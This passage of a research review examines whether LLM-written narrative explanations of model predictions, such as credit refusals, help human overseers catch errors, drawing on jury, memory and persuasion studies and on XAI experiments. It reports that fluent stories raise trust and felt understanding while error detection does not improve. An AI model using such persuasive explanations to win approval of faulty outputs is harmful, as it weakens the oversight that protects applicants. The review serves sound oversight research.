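Each side did better when its own evidence came in story order. The same hundred sentences led to guilty verdicts from 78% of students when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and from 31% when only the defense's was. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only about 33 students, assuming equal groups, but the pattern is clear. Sentence order has no bearing on whether the defendant was guilty, yet it changed many verdicts. Because the case had no agreed right answer, the experiment can't show whether story order made the students more accurate.

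Students who heard both sides in story order were also more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this, and it is hard to reconcile with their claim that a good rival story lowers confidence. One possible reason is that people feel surer when the material is easy to follow, even if it supports two opposite conclusions.

According to the story model, the employee knows what a complete account should contain, which should help her notice a missing link. If a story said only that the applicant had repaid his credit on time and that this lowered his score, she would probably ask why. But GPT-4 supplied a link by writing that the model "notes some risk", and a reader who already has an answer is less likely to ask the question. She is also in a similar position to the students in the 78% group, because she gets the case for refusal as a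 connected account, while the points in the applicant's favor stay in a table or don't reach her at all. The story model therefore predicts that she would approve more refusals, including wrong ones. The memory study suggests that she might also later remember a reason for the refusal that was in neither the record nor the story.

### Understanding and remembering stories

People seem to understand and remember stories better than expository texts, which are written to inform, such as essays and textbooks. Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, combined 150 comparisons from 37 articles, covering more than 33,000 participants. On average, stories had an advantage of 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.79). If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a story does better than about 71% of those who read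 an expository text. The estimated advantage was 0.72 for memory and 0.48 for comprehension, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Mar and colleagues compare their result with another meta-analysis, Clinton, Taylor and colleagues' *Inferential comprehension differences between narrative and expository texts*, which found an advantage of 0.36 for drawing inferences.

These averages don't show whether the story form itself helps. A story about friendship may be easier than an essay on geology because readers know more about friendship. In eight studies, the researchers tried to give both texts the same content. The average advantage in those studies was 0.57, almost the same as in the others, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, which is compatible with a large benefit or none. Results also varied enormously between studies. For memory, the less precise studies tended to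 report larger effects, which may mean that some disappointing results were never published.

Explaining a machine is closer to teaching how a mechanism works than to telling a story about friends. In Wolfe and Mienko's *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, 90 university students learned how blood circulates from either a narrative or an expository text. The scores that Mar and colleagues extracted from this experiment were similar for both kinds of text. Students who read the narrative scored 34% on memory, against 30% and 31% in the two expository comparisons, and 17% on comprehension, against 18% and 20%.

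Stories may help people remember the overall course of events but not the details. Romero, Paris and Brem's *Children's Comprehension and Local-to-Global Recall of Narrative and Expository Texts* reports a small experiment in which 32 fourth-graders recalled more of a narrative than of an expository text when they retold the whole text, but did no better on questions about local details. If adults are similar, the employee would remember the general course of the refusal, from overdrawn account to unemployment to rejection, and could notice a case whose reasons don't lead to its conclusion. The story would not help her notice a single wrong entry, such as "their own house".

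Stories may mislead readers about machines for the same reason that they are easy to follow. Mar and colleagues explain that readers use their knowledge of people to fill in what a text leaves out. If a character's friends hold a party without inviting her, readers infer that she feels hurt. A reader who applies the same knowledge to a scoring model may imagine a cautious loan officer weighing up the applicant, although the model has only calculated a number. The account will feel complete because the reader has added human motives to it. Mar and colleagues also warn teachers against forcing all information into narrative form.

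### Absorption and arguing back

Psychologists call the experience of becoming absorbed in a story "transportation". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, defined it as a melding of attention, imagery and feelings, focused on the events of the story. They proposed that absorbed readers are less able or less willing to dispute what they read. They drew partly on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's suggestion that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes extra effort.

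Green and Brock's main text was a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. In an experiment with 97 students, those who reported more absorption were more likely to hold beliefs that fit the story, such as that violence is common. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made no difference to how absorbed students were. This gives some reason to doubt that a label such as "this explanation may be inaccurate" would do much to keep a reader critical, although Green and Brock didn't test such a warning.

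Green and Brock had trouble measuring disagreement. When they asked readers to list their thoughts, they got reactions such as "Horrifying", which neither support nor oppose a claim. In the next experiment, they asked 69 students to go back through the story and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed students found fewer. This task is unusually close to an overseer's job, because the students had the text in front of them and were told to look for faults. But the researchers compared students who happened to be more or less absorbed, so noticing false notes could have made students lose interest in the story. In a later experiment with 258 students, Green and Brock used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and the students' beliefs then moved away from those in the story. That is better evidence that absorption affects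 belief, but it doesn't show whether absorption affects fault-finding.

*Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) combined nine experiments and found that narratives produced slightly less resistance, which includes counterarguing, than non-narrative messages. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Some results also go in the opposite direction from the average. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, gave three groups of Americans one of two messages in favor of public spending on childcare. One told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable care. The other made the same case without characters or plot. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they had argued against the message.

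| Sample | Counterarguing after the story | Counterarguing after the plain message |
|---|---|---|
| 1,747 adults from a national panel | 3.05 | 2.83 |
| 297 state legislators | 3.45 | 2.93 |
| 500 adults from an online recruitment site | 2.63 | 2.73 (no significant difference) |

The story provoked more argument in two of the three samples, and the difference was largest among the legislators. They are also the most like overseers, since they decide such matters for a living and their states were debating childcare bills. A bank employee who is responsible for her decisions might also resist a story more than a student would. But resistance only helps an overseer if it is directed at incorrect outputs. The legislators rated how much they disputed a message, and nobody measured whether they had found a mistake in it.

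Absorption should therefore make faults harder for the employee to find, and a more vivid portrait of the young man and his debts should make this harder still. But Green and Appel (2024) note in their review *Narrative Transportation* that readers may become critical and stop being absorbed when a story contradicts their own experience. A loan officer who has watched hundreds of prompt payers clear their debts might question the claim that prompt payment is a bad sign, while a new employee would have no such experience to draw on.

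### Details that make an account seem likelier

Adding a detail to an account can only make it less likely to be true, or leave its probability unchanged. For any claims A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

People often judge an account to be more likely when it includes more detail, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known example, they described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In another experiment, one group of forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would then break down. They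 gave higher estimates than a second group, which was asked only about the break in relations. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving it a cause.

GPT-4's account of the mislabeled lighthouse has the same structure, because it added the missile trail to the tested finding about the cloud. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the cloud mattered and thinks that, if it did, there is a 30% chance the reason was its resemblance to a missile trail. The full account then has a 27% chance of being true, but it is likely to feel more convincing than the claim about the cloud alone because it explains why the cloud mattered. If a narrator adds a plausible cause to each finding, its explanations could become more persuasive as they become less likely to be true.

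Details also give a checker more to test. The employee can check "their own house" against the record and find the mistake, whereas a vague sentence about the applicant's circumstances would give her nothing to compare. Lawyers exploit this in court. Hastie and Pennington describe how the prosecution in the O.J. Simpson trial committed itself early to a detailed account of the police investigation, and the defense then found many small inconsistencies in what the criminalists said they had done. The defense had the time and motive to look for them. If the employee has neither, she is more likely to take the details as a sign that the writer knows the case.

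### The feeling of understanding

People also overrate how well they understand mechanisms. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked participants to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zippers and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how the devices work. Participants rated their understanding lower afterwards, because they had noticed which steps they couldn't explain.

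Rozenblit and Keil found that the illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, including knowledge of stories such as film plots. People seem to know fairly well whether they can retell a plot. But an employee who can retell the story of the refused loan has reason to be confident only that she knows the story, not that she understands the scoring model. If she confuses the two, the narrative will have led her to overestimate her understanding of the model.

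The same research suggests a remedy, which is to have her write down how the model got from an overdrawn account to a refusal. She would quickly find that the story gives no rule for how much an overdraft counts, or for whether it counts more when the applicant is also unemployed. A smooth account makes her less likely to notice this because it gives her little reason to write out the steps.

### From murder trials to credit scores

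Of these findings, the one on absorption probably applies least to automated decisions. The texts that Green and Brock used were three to twenty pages long and dealt with murder, kidnapping and survival, while the credit story has at most eight sentences and concerns 750 DM. An employee reading her fortieth explanation of the day is more likely to be bored than absorbed. Absorption could matter more in long accounts of an AI agent pursuing a goal and meeting setbacks.

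The memory advantage of stories has limited value for a single loan decision, because the explanation stays on the screen while the employee decides. It would be more useful to someone comparing many cases over several weeks, but Mar and colleagues found only four studies that tested people after a delay.

Gap-filling and the conjunction fallacy are the effects most likely to appear with short explanations, because they need neither length nor drama. Linda's description is a few sentences long, and adding one cause changed the forecasters' estimates. Applying the story model requires more caution, because Pennington and Hastie's students had to organize a hundred sentences of conflicting evidence themselves, whereas the employee receives a finished story and a recommendation. She therefore does less of the work that would show her where the evidence doesn't fit together.

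The childcare messages are a reason not to assume that any of these effects will be the same size, or even go in the same direction, for bank employees as for students.

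## Whether stories improve understanding of a system

Researchers have also tested explanatory stories on people trying to understand a machine-learning model. Most asked participants how well they understood the model, and only a few checked whether participants understood it correctly.

### What readers say about the stories

Martens and colleagues ran four surveys of GPT-4's stories, the first three of which collected opinions. In the first, they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them photographs that a classifier had mislabeled. Respondents wrote two lines on what might have caused each mistake, then compared their account with GPT-4's. The final sample was 82 people, who gave 492 answers. They found GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of answers when it was based on a counterfactual, such as the blurred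 cloud, and in 66.8% when it was not.

The researchers tested both figures against 50%, which is easy to exceed because ties counted in GPT-4's favor. If every respondent had seen no difference between the two accounts, the result would have been 100%. The gap between the two figures is more informative. Two-thirds of answers favored GPT-4 or called a tie even when its story was guesswork, and evidence about the classifier raised that share by less than nine points. Respondents took 5 seconds on average to judge a story, compared with 68 seconds to write one. Martens and colleagues present this as a gain in speed, but five seconds leaves little time to question a story's claims.

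In the second survey, 66 people from the same website each read two stories based on SHAP values, and they judged the stories convincing interpretations of the model's prediction in 93.2% of cases. Most (79.7%) also felt more confident in their understanding with the stories than without them, although they had seen no SHAP charts or other explanations for comparison. In the example that Martens and colleagues print, they also told readers that the model had correctly predicted that the student would fail mathematics, which gave readers little reason to doubt the story.

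The third survey went to data scientists from the researchers' network, 36 of whom passed an attention check. They saw the SHAP values and charts as well as the stories, and found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. Only 38.9% said the stories made them more confident in their understanding, but 91.7% expected the stories to do this for a general audience. Five objected that the stories contained assumptions that might be wrong, and one commenter described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". So the readers who could check the stories against the numbers were less impressed by them. They may have noticed faults, or they may already have been able to read the charts.

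Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, describe an early pilot in which 20 untrained readers rated both short prose accounts and bar graphs of the same predictions on a scale from 1 to 5. The predictions were about house prices and students' results.

| Statement | Prose | Bar graph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the algorithm works | 4.44 | 4.07 | 0.37 |
| The explanation is useful | 4.54 | 4.07 | 0.47 |
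| It helps me know when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 | 0.77 |
| It is clear and understandable | 4.55 | 3.57 | 0.98 |
| It is sufficiently detailed | 4.17 | 2.99 | 1.18 |

Prose scored higher on every statement, but its lead was smallest on the statement about understanding the algorithm. Its lead was largest on the one about detail, although each account covered only the three most influential inputs. The researchers had picked the prose accounts they rated best, so the pilot shows how people react to good examples rather than typical ones. Nobody tested whether participants actually knew when to trust the algorithm.

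*ContextualSHAP* (2025), which also relied on ratings, reports that laypeople rated SHAP charts as more understandable with accompanying text, and more understandable still when the text suited their background. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models did the rating. They scored explanations with text and a plot above text alone on all eight scales, but their scores are not evidence that a person would understand either version.

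### Feeling surer after fifteen seconds

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured the feeling of understanding in a larger experiment. They showed 128 people seven visual explanations of a model's output, including a ranking of credit-risk factors and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Each person saw every image twice, once by itself and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The texts were narratives only in the loose sense, since they were prose under fixed headings that covered what the model does, how to read the image and what it shows in this case.

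With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding ratings went up for 55.5% of participants and down for 25.8%. Because seeing the images twice could have affected the ratings, the researchers also compared ratings from participants' first viewing only. The gain in self-rated understanding was still 0.35 points, but the gain in trust fell to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant.

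No question in the experiment had a right answer, and the time participants spent on each page is a further reason for doubt. The text about the circuit board is nearly 200 words long, which typically takes most of a minute to read. The median time on that page, including the time to enter the ratings, was 14.8 seconds, slightly less than on the page without the text. Yet the circuit board produced the largest increase in felt understanding, at 0.53 points. Some participants may have quickly found the one fact they needed, that yellow marks the regions with a strong influence on the model. But others probably felt they understood more without having read most of the explanation.

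In an earlier sample of 63 people, who saw texts by the older GPT-4o, median time on the page nearly doubled with the texts, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, so these people probably did read them. Their felt understanding rose by 0.43 points, not much more than in the main sample.

The circuit-board text also mentioned that such heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. This figure gives readers a reason to think well of heatmaps but doesn't help them understand this one. When Truss and colleagues left out the two cases whose texts contained favorable figures like this, the gain in felt understanding shrank only slightly, to 0.31 points.

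Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have helped people understand the images, or that a logical-sounding explanation may have created an "illusion" of understanding, as when people overestimate how well they understand zippers. Nearly all of the increase in trust went along with the increase in felt understanding. If feeling that they understand a system makes people trust it more, an employee who wrongly believes that she understands the scoring model will also trust it more.

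### Sixty-eight people, four questions

The fourth survey by Martens and colleagues did include questions with right answers. Sixty-eight people acted as bank employees and answered each of four questions twice, once using a story and once using a SHAP chart.

| Task | Success with a story | Success with a SHAP chart | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of why the applicant got this assessment | 83.8% | 33.8% | 50 points |
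| Predict how the model's decision would shift if two features rose or fell | 64.7% | 48.5% | 16.2 points |
| Choose the statement that corresponds to the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% | 5.9 points (not significant) |
| Make a credit decision ("success" means agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0 |

Marusich and colleagues say the survey showed that stories tended to improve objective understanding greatly. The results on the summary question fit that description, but the question favored the stories because GPT-4 had been instructed to end each one with a summary. Readers could compare the closing sentences with the answer choices, while people given a chart had to work out a summary themselves. A ready-made summary is useful to a bank employee who has to tell an applicant why he was refused, but she can repeat it without knowing how the model uses his savings or employment.

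People without training also find SHAP charts hard, which made the chart a weak comparison for the stories. If the summary question offered three answers, guessing would have got about 33% right, almost exactly what people scored with the chart. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which collected experts' views on explanations under the GDPR, one expert called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me", and another thought plain written text would suit consumers better. A plain list, such as "overdrawn account: counted strongly against him; unemployment: counted against him", would have been a fairer comparison and might have worked as well as the stories.

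When people only had to find the statement that matched the explanation, however, they succeeded 61.7% of the time with a chart, close to their result with a story. This suggests that much of the 50-point gap came from having to compose a summary rather than from trouble reading the charts.

The prediction question tests simulatability, so it is a better measure of whether people understood the model. Forty-four of the 68 answered correctly with a story and 33 with a chart. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether stories are better. A two-sided test would double it to about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The story and the chart also concerned different applicants, so one case may have been easier.

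SHAP values don't show what would happen if an applicant's savings doubled, so to answer this question people also had to use what they already knew about lending. A story about a young man short of money makes that knowledge easy to apply. This works as long as the model's predictions match what a sensible lender would decide. A question about an input that the model treats strangely, such as prompt repayment, would be harder and more useful to an overseer.

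On the credit decision, 30 of the 68 people agreed with the model in each format. Martens and colleagues take this as a sign that people can understand the model's reasons and still decide differently, which would be a good habit in an overseer. But participants weren't asked to spot a wrong prediction, so the survey results don't show who disagreed for good reasons and who guessed.

Respondents' impressions of speed also differed from the measurements. Most (72.1%) preferred the stories for speed of understanding, but people took 10.6% longer on average to answer from a story, a difference that wasn't significant. Martens and colleagues argue that the extra time was worthwhile because people who spent longer on a story answered more accurately, whereas time spent on a chart had no significant effect. But the estimated benefit of each extra second was almost the same for stories (0.00059)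 and charts (0.00061). The chart estimate was less certain, not meaningfully smaller, so these results are no evidence that time was better spent on stories than on charts. The link between time and accuracy may also arise because careful people both read slowly and answer well.

### The same facts, with and without a storyteller

Milesi, Mejia-Domenzain and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the effect of storytelling in *Piecing Data Connections Together Like a Puzzle*. Their experiment tested data storytelling, which supplements a chart with highlights, notes and a title that states its main point. The 128 participants answered multiple-choice questions about four charts and maps on subjects such as colonialism and tax revenue. Two had storytelling elements and two were plain, with the same background information in a footnote.

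| What the question required | Correct with storytelling | Correct with a plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a data point | 89% | 84% |
| Understanding an insight | 86% | 71% |
| Applying it | 46% | 41% |
| Analyzing the data | 42% | 46% |
| Evaluating a claim or conclusion | 23% | 24% |
| All questions | 57% | 53% |

Apart from the overall result, only the 15-point gain in understanding was statistically significant. A title that states the main point should help most with understanding, just as GPT-4's closing summaries helped people choose a summary. The advantage disappeared once participants had to go beyond the message. An employee deciding whether a refusal is justified faces a task more like the last two kinds of question. However, participants scored so low on the evaluation questions with both versions that these may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

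Participants also wrote short texts based on the charts. These averaged 0.66 evaluative sentences after the storytelling versions and 0.86 after the plain ones. Milesi and colleagues suggest that people may be less inclined to engage critically with a narrative that someone has already supplied. The difference wasn't significant, so it is only a reason to run a larger experiment.

In *Data Comics for Education*, Shan, Echeverria and colleagues (2026) used comic strips, which are closer to stories in the strict sense because their panels follow a sequence. Sixty university students answered questions about climate data more accurately from comics than from ordinary charts, especially on comprehension, regardless of how well they could already read charts. However, the questions covered only finding and understanding information, the two levels at which the students in a storytelling experiment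 have the most to gain. Shan and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison in which comics about people's personal data were more engaging than annotated charts but did not significantly improve accuracy or recall.

In both experiments, people who knew the data chose the message. Shan and colleagues planned the content and order of the panels and had two reviewers check the insights before using an image generator for the drawings. Nobody planned or checked the story of the refused loan in this way. If a story conveys its message more effectively and the message is the false claim that the applicant owns his house, more readers will believe it.

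### Whether wording or content does the work

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, varied the content of explanations separately from their format. They asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from an AI model. Each participant received no explanation, SHAP scores, or one of two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives a single alternative. In an invented example, the predicted price would be €50,000 lower if the living area were 92 square meters instead of 110. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 88 to 96 square meters. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to see explanations as sentences, a table or a graphic.

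In the first 20 trials, participants saw the AI's prediction with its explanation and then estimated the true price. Only the group with intervals did significantly better than the group without explanations. The result held when the researchers accounted for whether the explanations used sentences or graphics, so the content of the explanations seems to have mattered.

This doesn't show that format is unimportant. Röber and colleagues used format as a control and did not set out to rank sentences against tables and graphics. They had only about 20 people for each of the twelve combinations of content and format. Their sentences also stated conditions and were not stories. The evidence for what they call the "superiority" of interval explanations is also weaker than they suggest, because the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

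Better price estimates are also weak evidence of understanding, because the AI's prediction was on the screen and participants could improve their estimates just by staying closer to it. The next 20 trials were a stricter test, in which participants saw only the details of a house and had to guess what the AI would predict. No group was significantly better at this than any other, even though some had received 20 rounds of explanations and one had received none.

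This result is less encouraging than the one from the prediction question in the loan survey, where people could see the explanation as they answered. An explanation may help someone interpret one case without giving her knowledge that carries over to others. The employee needs that knowledge to notice when a model starts to behave differently. In a final set of 30 trials, participants chose between their own estimate and the AI's. When they had full details of the house, those in the interval group chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than those who had received no explanations, although they were no better at predicting the model's output.

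### Telling a good model from a bad one

*Conversational Explanations* (2025) tests understanding with a task closer to an overseer's job. Participants look at five images that three classifiers have all labeled the same way, with an explanation for each label. They then have to pick the classifier that is most accurate on other images. Since the labels are identical, only the explanations can help them choose. A bank could run the same test with three scoring models that refuse the same five applicants, where one of the models penalizes prompt repayment.

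The researchers selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so participants could succeed by choosing the explanations that looked most sensible. This strategy would be risky with stories because GPT-4 could probably make all three models sound equally reasonable. A test of stories should therefore include a model whose fault is visible in its SHAP values, to see whether people still find the fault after a language model turns those values into prose.

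## Whether stories improve decisions, calibration and the detection of errors

A bank employee who understands a story correctly still has to decide whether the output it explains is right. Marusich and colleagues tested most directly whether stories help with that decision, because they compared predictions with and without explanations and knew the right answer in every case.

### More reliance without better decisions

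Half of the 320 participants judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. The other half judged whether a person in US census data earned more than the equivalent of $50,000 in 1994. In each of 20 cases, participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. They chose an answer, rated their confidence and then learned whether they had been right. Some participants saw the prediction without an explanation, while others also read one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. These explanations were narratives only in the loose sense. They appeared word by word, partly to keep people from skipping them.

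The explanations increased reliance but did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that the persuasive ones would lower it. The increase in reliance was significant only with neutral explanations, not with mildly or extremely persuasive ones. Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues found no evidence that explanations changed calibration.

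The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow it in five more cases out of 100 without making them more selective about when they follow it. On average, they gain 3.5 right answers and lose 1.5, so their accuracy rises by only two percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily miss an increase that small.

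According to Marusich and colleagues, when people read explanations, their reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, so they were less selective than people who saw only the prediction. The earlier 100-case example has the same pattern, in which the gains and losses from extra reliance cancelled out. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and each participant saw only about six wrong predictions.

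Another exploratory analysis counted the participants who were more accurate than the AI. They made up 30.0% of those who saw predictions alone, 31.2% of those with neutral explanations, 22.5% with mildly persuasive ones and 23.8% with extremely persuasive ones. With 80 people in each group, the largest gap is seven people, and the differences weren't significant. The measure is also crude, because someone who followed every prediction would tie with the AI, and a single lucky override would be enough to beat it.

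Explanations had a slightly better effect on people judging used cars. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in 16 German listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and specifications, and three car experts had decided the right answers. The researchers chose listings for which the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also read a short prose explanation.

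| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Discrimination | 9.9 points | 12.3 points |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, which the researchers call appropriate reliance, from about 62% to 65%. The gain was of borderline statistical significance and came entirely from people accepting more right advice, since they did not reject wrong advice more often. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong rose slightly, but the rise was well within the range of chance. Someone who accepted all the advice could expect to score 75%, which was higher than any group's score.

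Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the verdicts agreed, people who saw them caught 25.0% of the AI's errors, while people who saw only the overall advice caught 37.5%. Agreement wasn't evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants seem to have taken consistency as a sign of correctness, as jurors may do with a coherent story. Seeing the verdicts conflict didn't lead people to reject more wrong advice.

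### Longer explanations and confidence

People may also feel surer of an answer simply because more text accompanies it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely it was that a language model had answered a question correctly. The questions were trivia or difficult multiple-choice questions from subjects in which most participants had no training. In part of the research, the explanations came in three lengths. The long ones were typically about 60 to 115 words and the short ones about 25 to 35. The shortest gave no reasons, only a degree of confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

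Participants were more confident in the answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons, and more confident still with long ones. To test whether this confidence was useful, the researchers calculated how often a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Participants scored 0.57 when they had only the statement of confidence and 0.54 with long explanations, so the additional text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The language models' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

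One of the questions shows why the text helped so little. It asks what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but one of its short explanations was that velocity "is conserved in collisions". This is false, because collisions conserve momentum, not velocity. A reader who knows some physics would see the mistake, but the explanation would sound plausible to anyone else.

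Steyvers and colleagues then examined the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared with answers the model gave a low probability. They did this by reanalyzing only the cases in which the two had matched. In those cases, participants' confidence was better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. When participants chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

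Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps oversight even when the person doesn't have a better one. A bank employee who doubts a refusal can send it to a colleague instead of deciding it herself. An experiment that counts only correct final answers doesn't measure this benefit.

### Unfamiliar inputs, judged by language models

An overseer is especially important when a model receives inputs unlike its training data. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help in that situation, using two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. The same two models wrote the explanations. They made 2,730 judgments across five experiments.

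They judged a model that forecast the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the model's SHAP values into explanations of up to six bullet points, which are narratives only in a very loose sense. The table compares judgments made with and without these explanations. In both cases, the judges had the SHAP values and the same additional information.

| Task | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
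|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in the experiment with a placebic control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without explanations of those weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a forecast from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
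| Recognize a forecast from distorted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was significant, but three favored the explanations. The estimates were imprecise because there were only 60 weeks of test data, so the results are compatible with either a modest benefit or none.

In the placebic control, the judges received an explanation of a different week's forecast. They were right 45.8% of the time, about as often as with the real explanation or with none. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebic one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that any text raised confidence, whatever its content. The figures fit that conclusion, but the increase with placebic text was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

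The clearest result came when the researchers distorted the figures for previous weeks, making the household appear to use unusually little electricity in the cold season and unusually much in the warm season. They then reran the forecasting model and had the language models explain its new forecasts. The judges flagged 30.0% of these forecasts as unreliable without the explanations, but only 15.0% with them. The judges also became slightly more likely to accept the sound forecasts, so the explanations seem to have made them readier to call any forecast reliable. The gap between their acceptance rates for sound and unsound forecasts shrank from 25 percentage points to 13.

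The explanations described the SHAP values for the distorted inputs as if they made sense. Similarly, a story that accurately reported the reasons for a refusal would not alert the bank employee to a typing error in the applicant's savings.

It is uncertain how far this applies to people. A language model produces a confidence rating on request, and that number may have little in common with the feeling that leads a person to stop checking. Unlike language models, people also get bored and rush when they review many cases in a day. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect could be larger in people, who are typically more easily swayed by fluent prose, but a person might also find it odd that a house used so little electricity in January. They also cite research suggesting that language models are less reliable at checking numbers than at judging broad qualities such as clarity, and these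 tasks depend on numbers. Their result is a good reason to run the same test with people, but a bank can't use it to estimate how many errors its employees would miss.

### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

Explanations were much more useful for questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten of its logical reasoning questions, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either ChatGPT-5's probability for each option, an explanation by a human expert or one by ChatGPT-5.

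| What students saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and more often chose the right option when it was wrong. They were the only group to score above ChatGPT-5's own 60%. Of their 24-point advantage over students who saw only the answers, 16 points came from accepting right answers and 8 from correcting wrong ones.

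The gain in accuracy is large, but the evidence on correcting errors is weaker. Each group had 20 students, who all saw the same four wrong answers. Those who read ChatGPT-5's explanations made 38 of a possible 80 corrections, compared with 22 for those who saw only the answers. The result could have been quite different with four other questions. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for the correction of errors. These are different measures, so one of the figures is probably a mistake, and it is unclear how strong the evidence on corrections is. Even with the most helpful explanations, students missed more than half of the errors.

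The same researchers got different results with visual puzzles, in which a person must find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students first solved the puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

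In another experiment with puzzles, 100 students worked either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. Those working alone got 24.6% right, while the supported groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another. Students who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any supported group, and those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, the highest. The differences in correction rates narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

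Probabilities were therefore the most promising support for the puzzles, but students who saw them on the LSAT questions had the lowest accuracy. This may be partly because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong LSAT answers, whereas its probabilities for the puzzles were more spread out. Explanations and probabilities both depend on the system that produces them, so neither is likely to be better for every task.

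### Explanations compared with bare predictions

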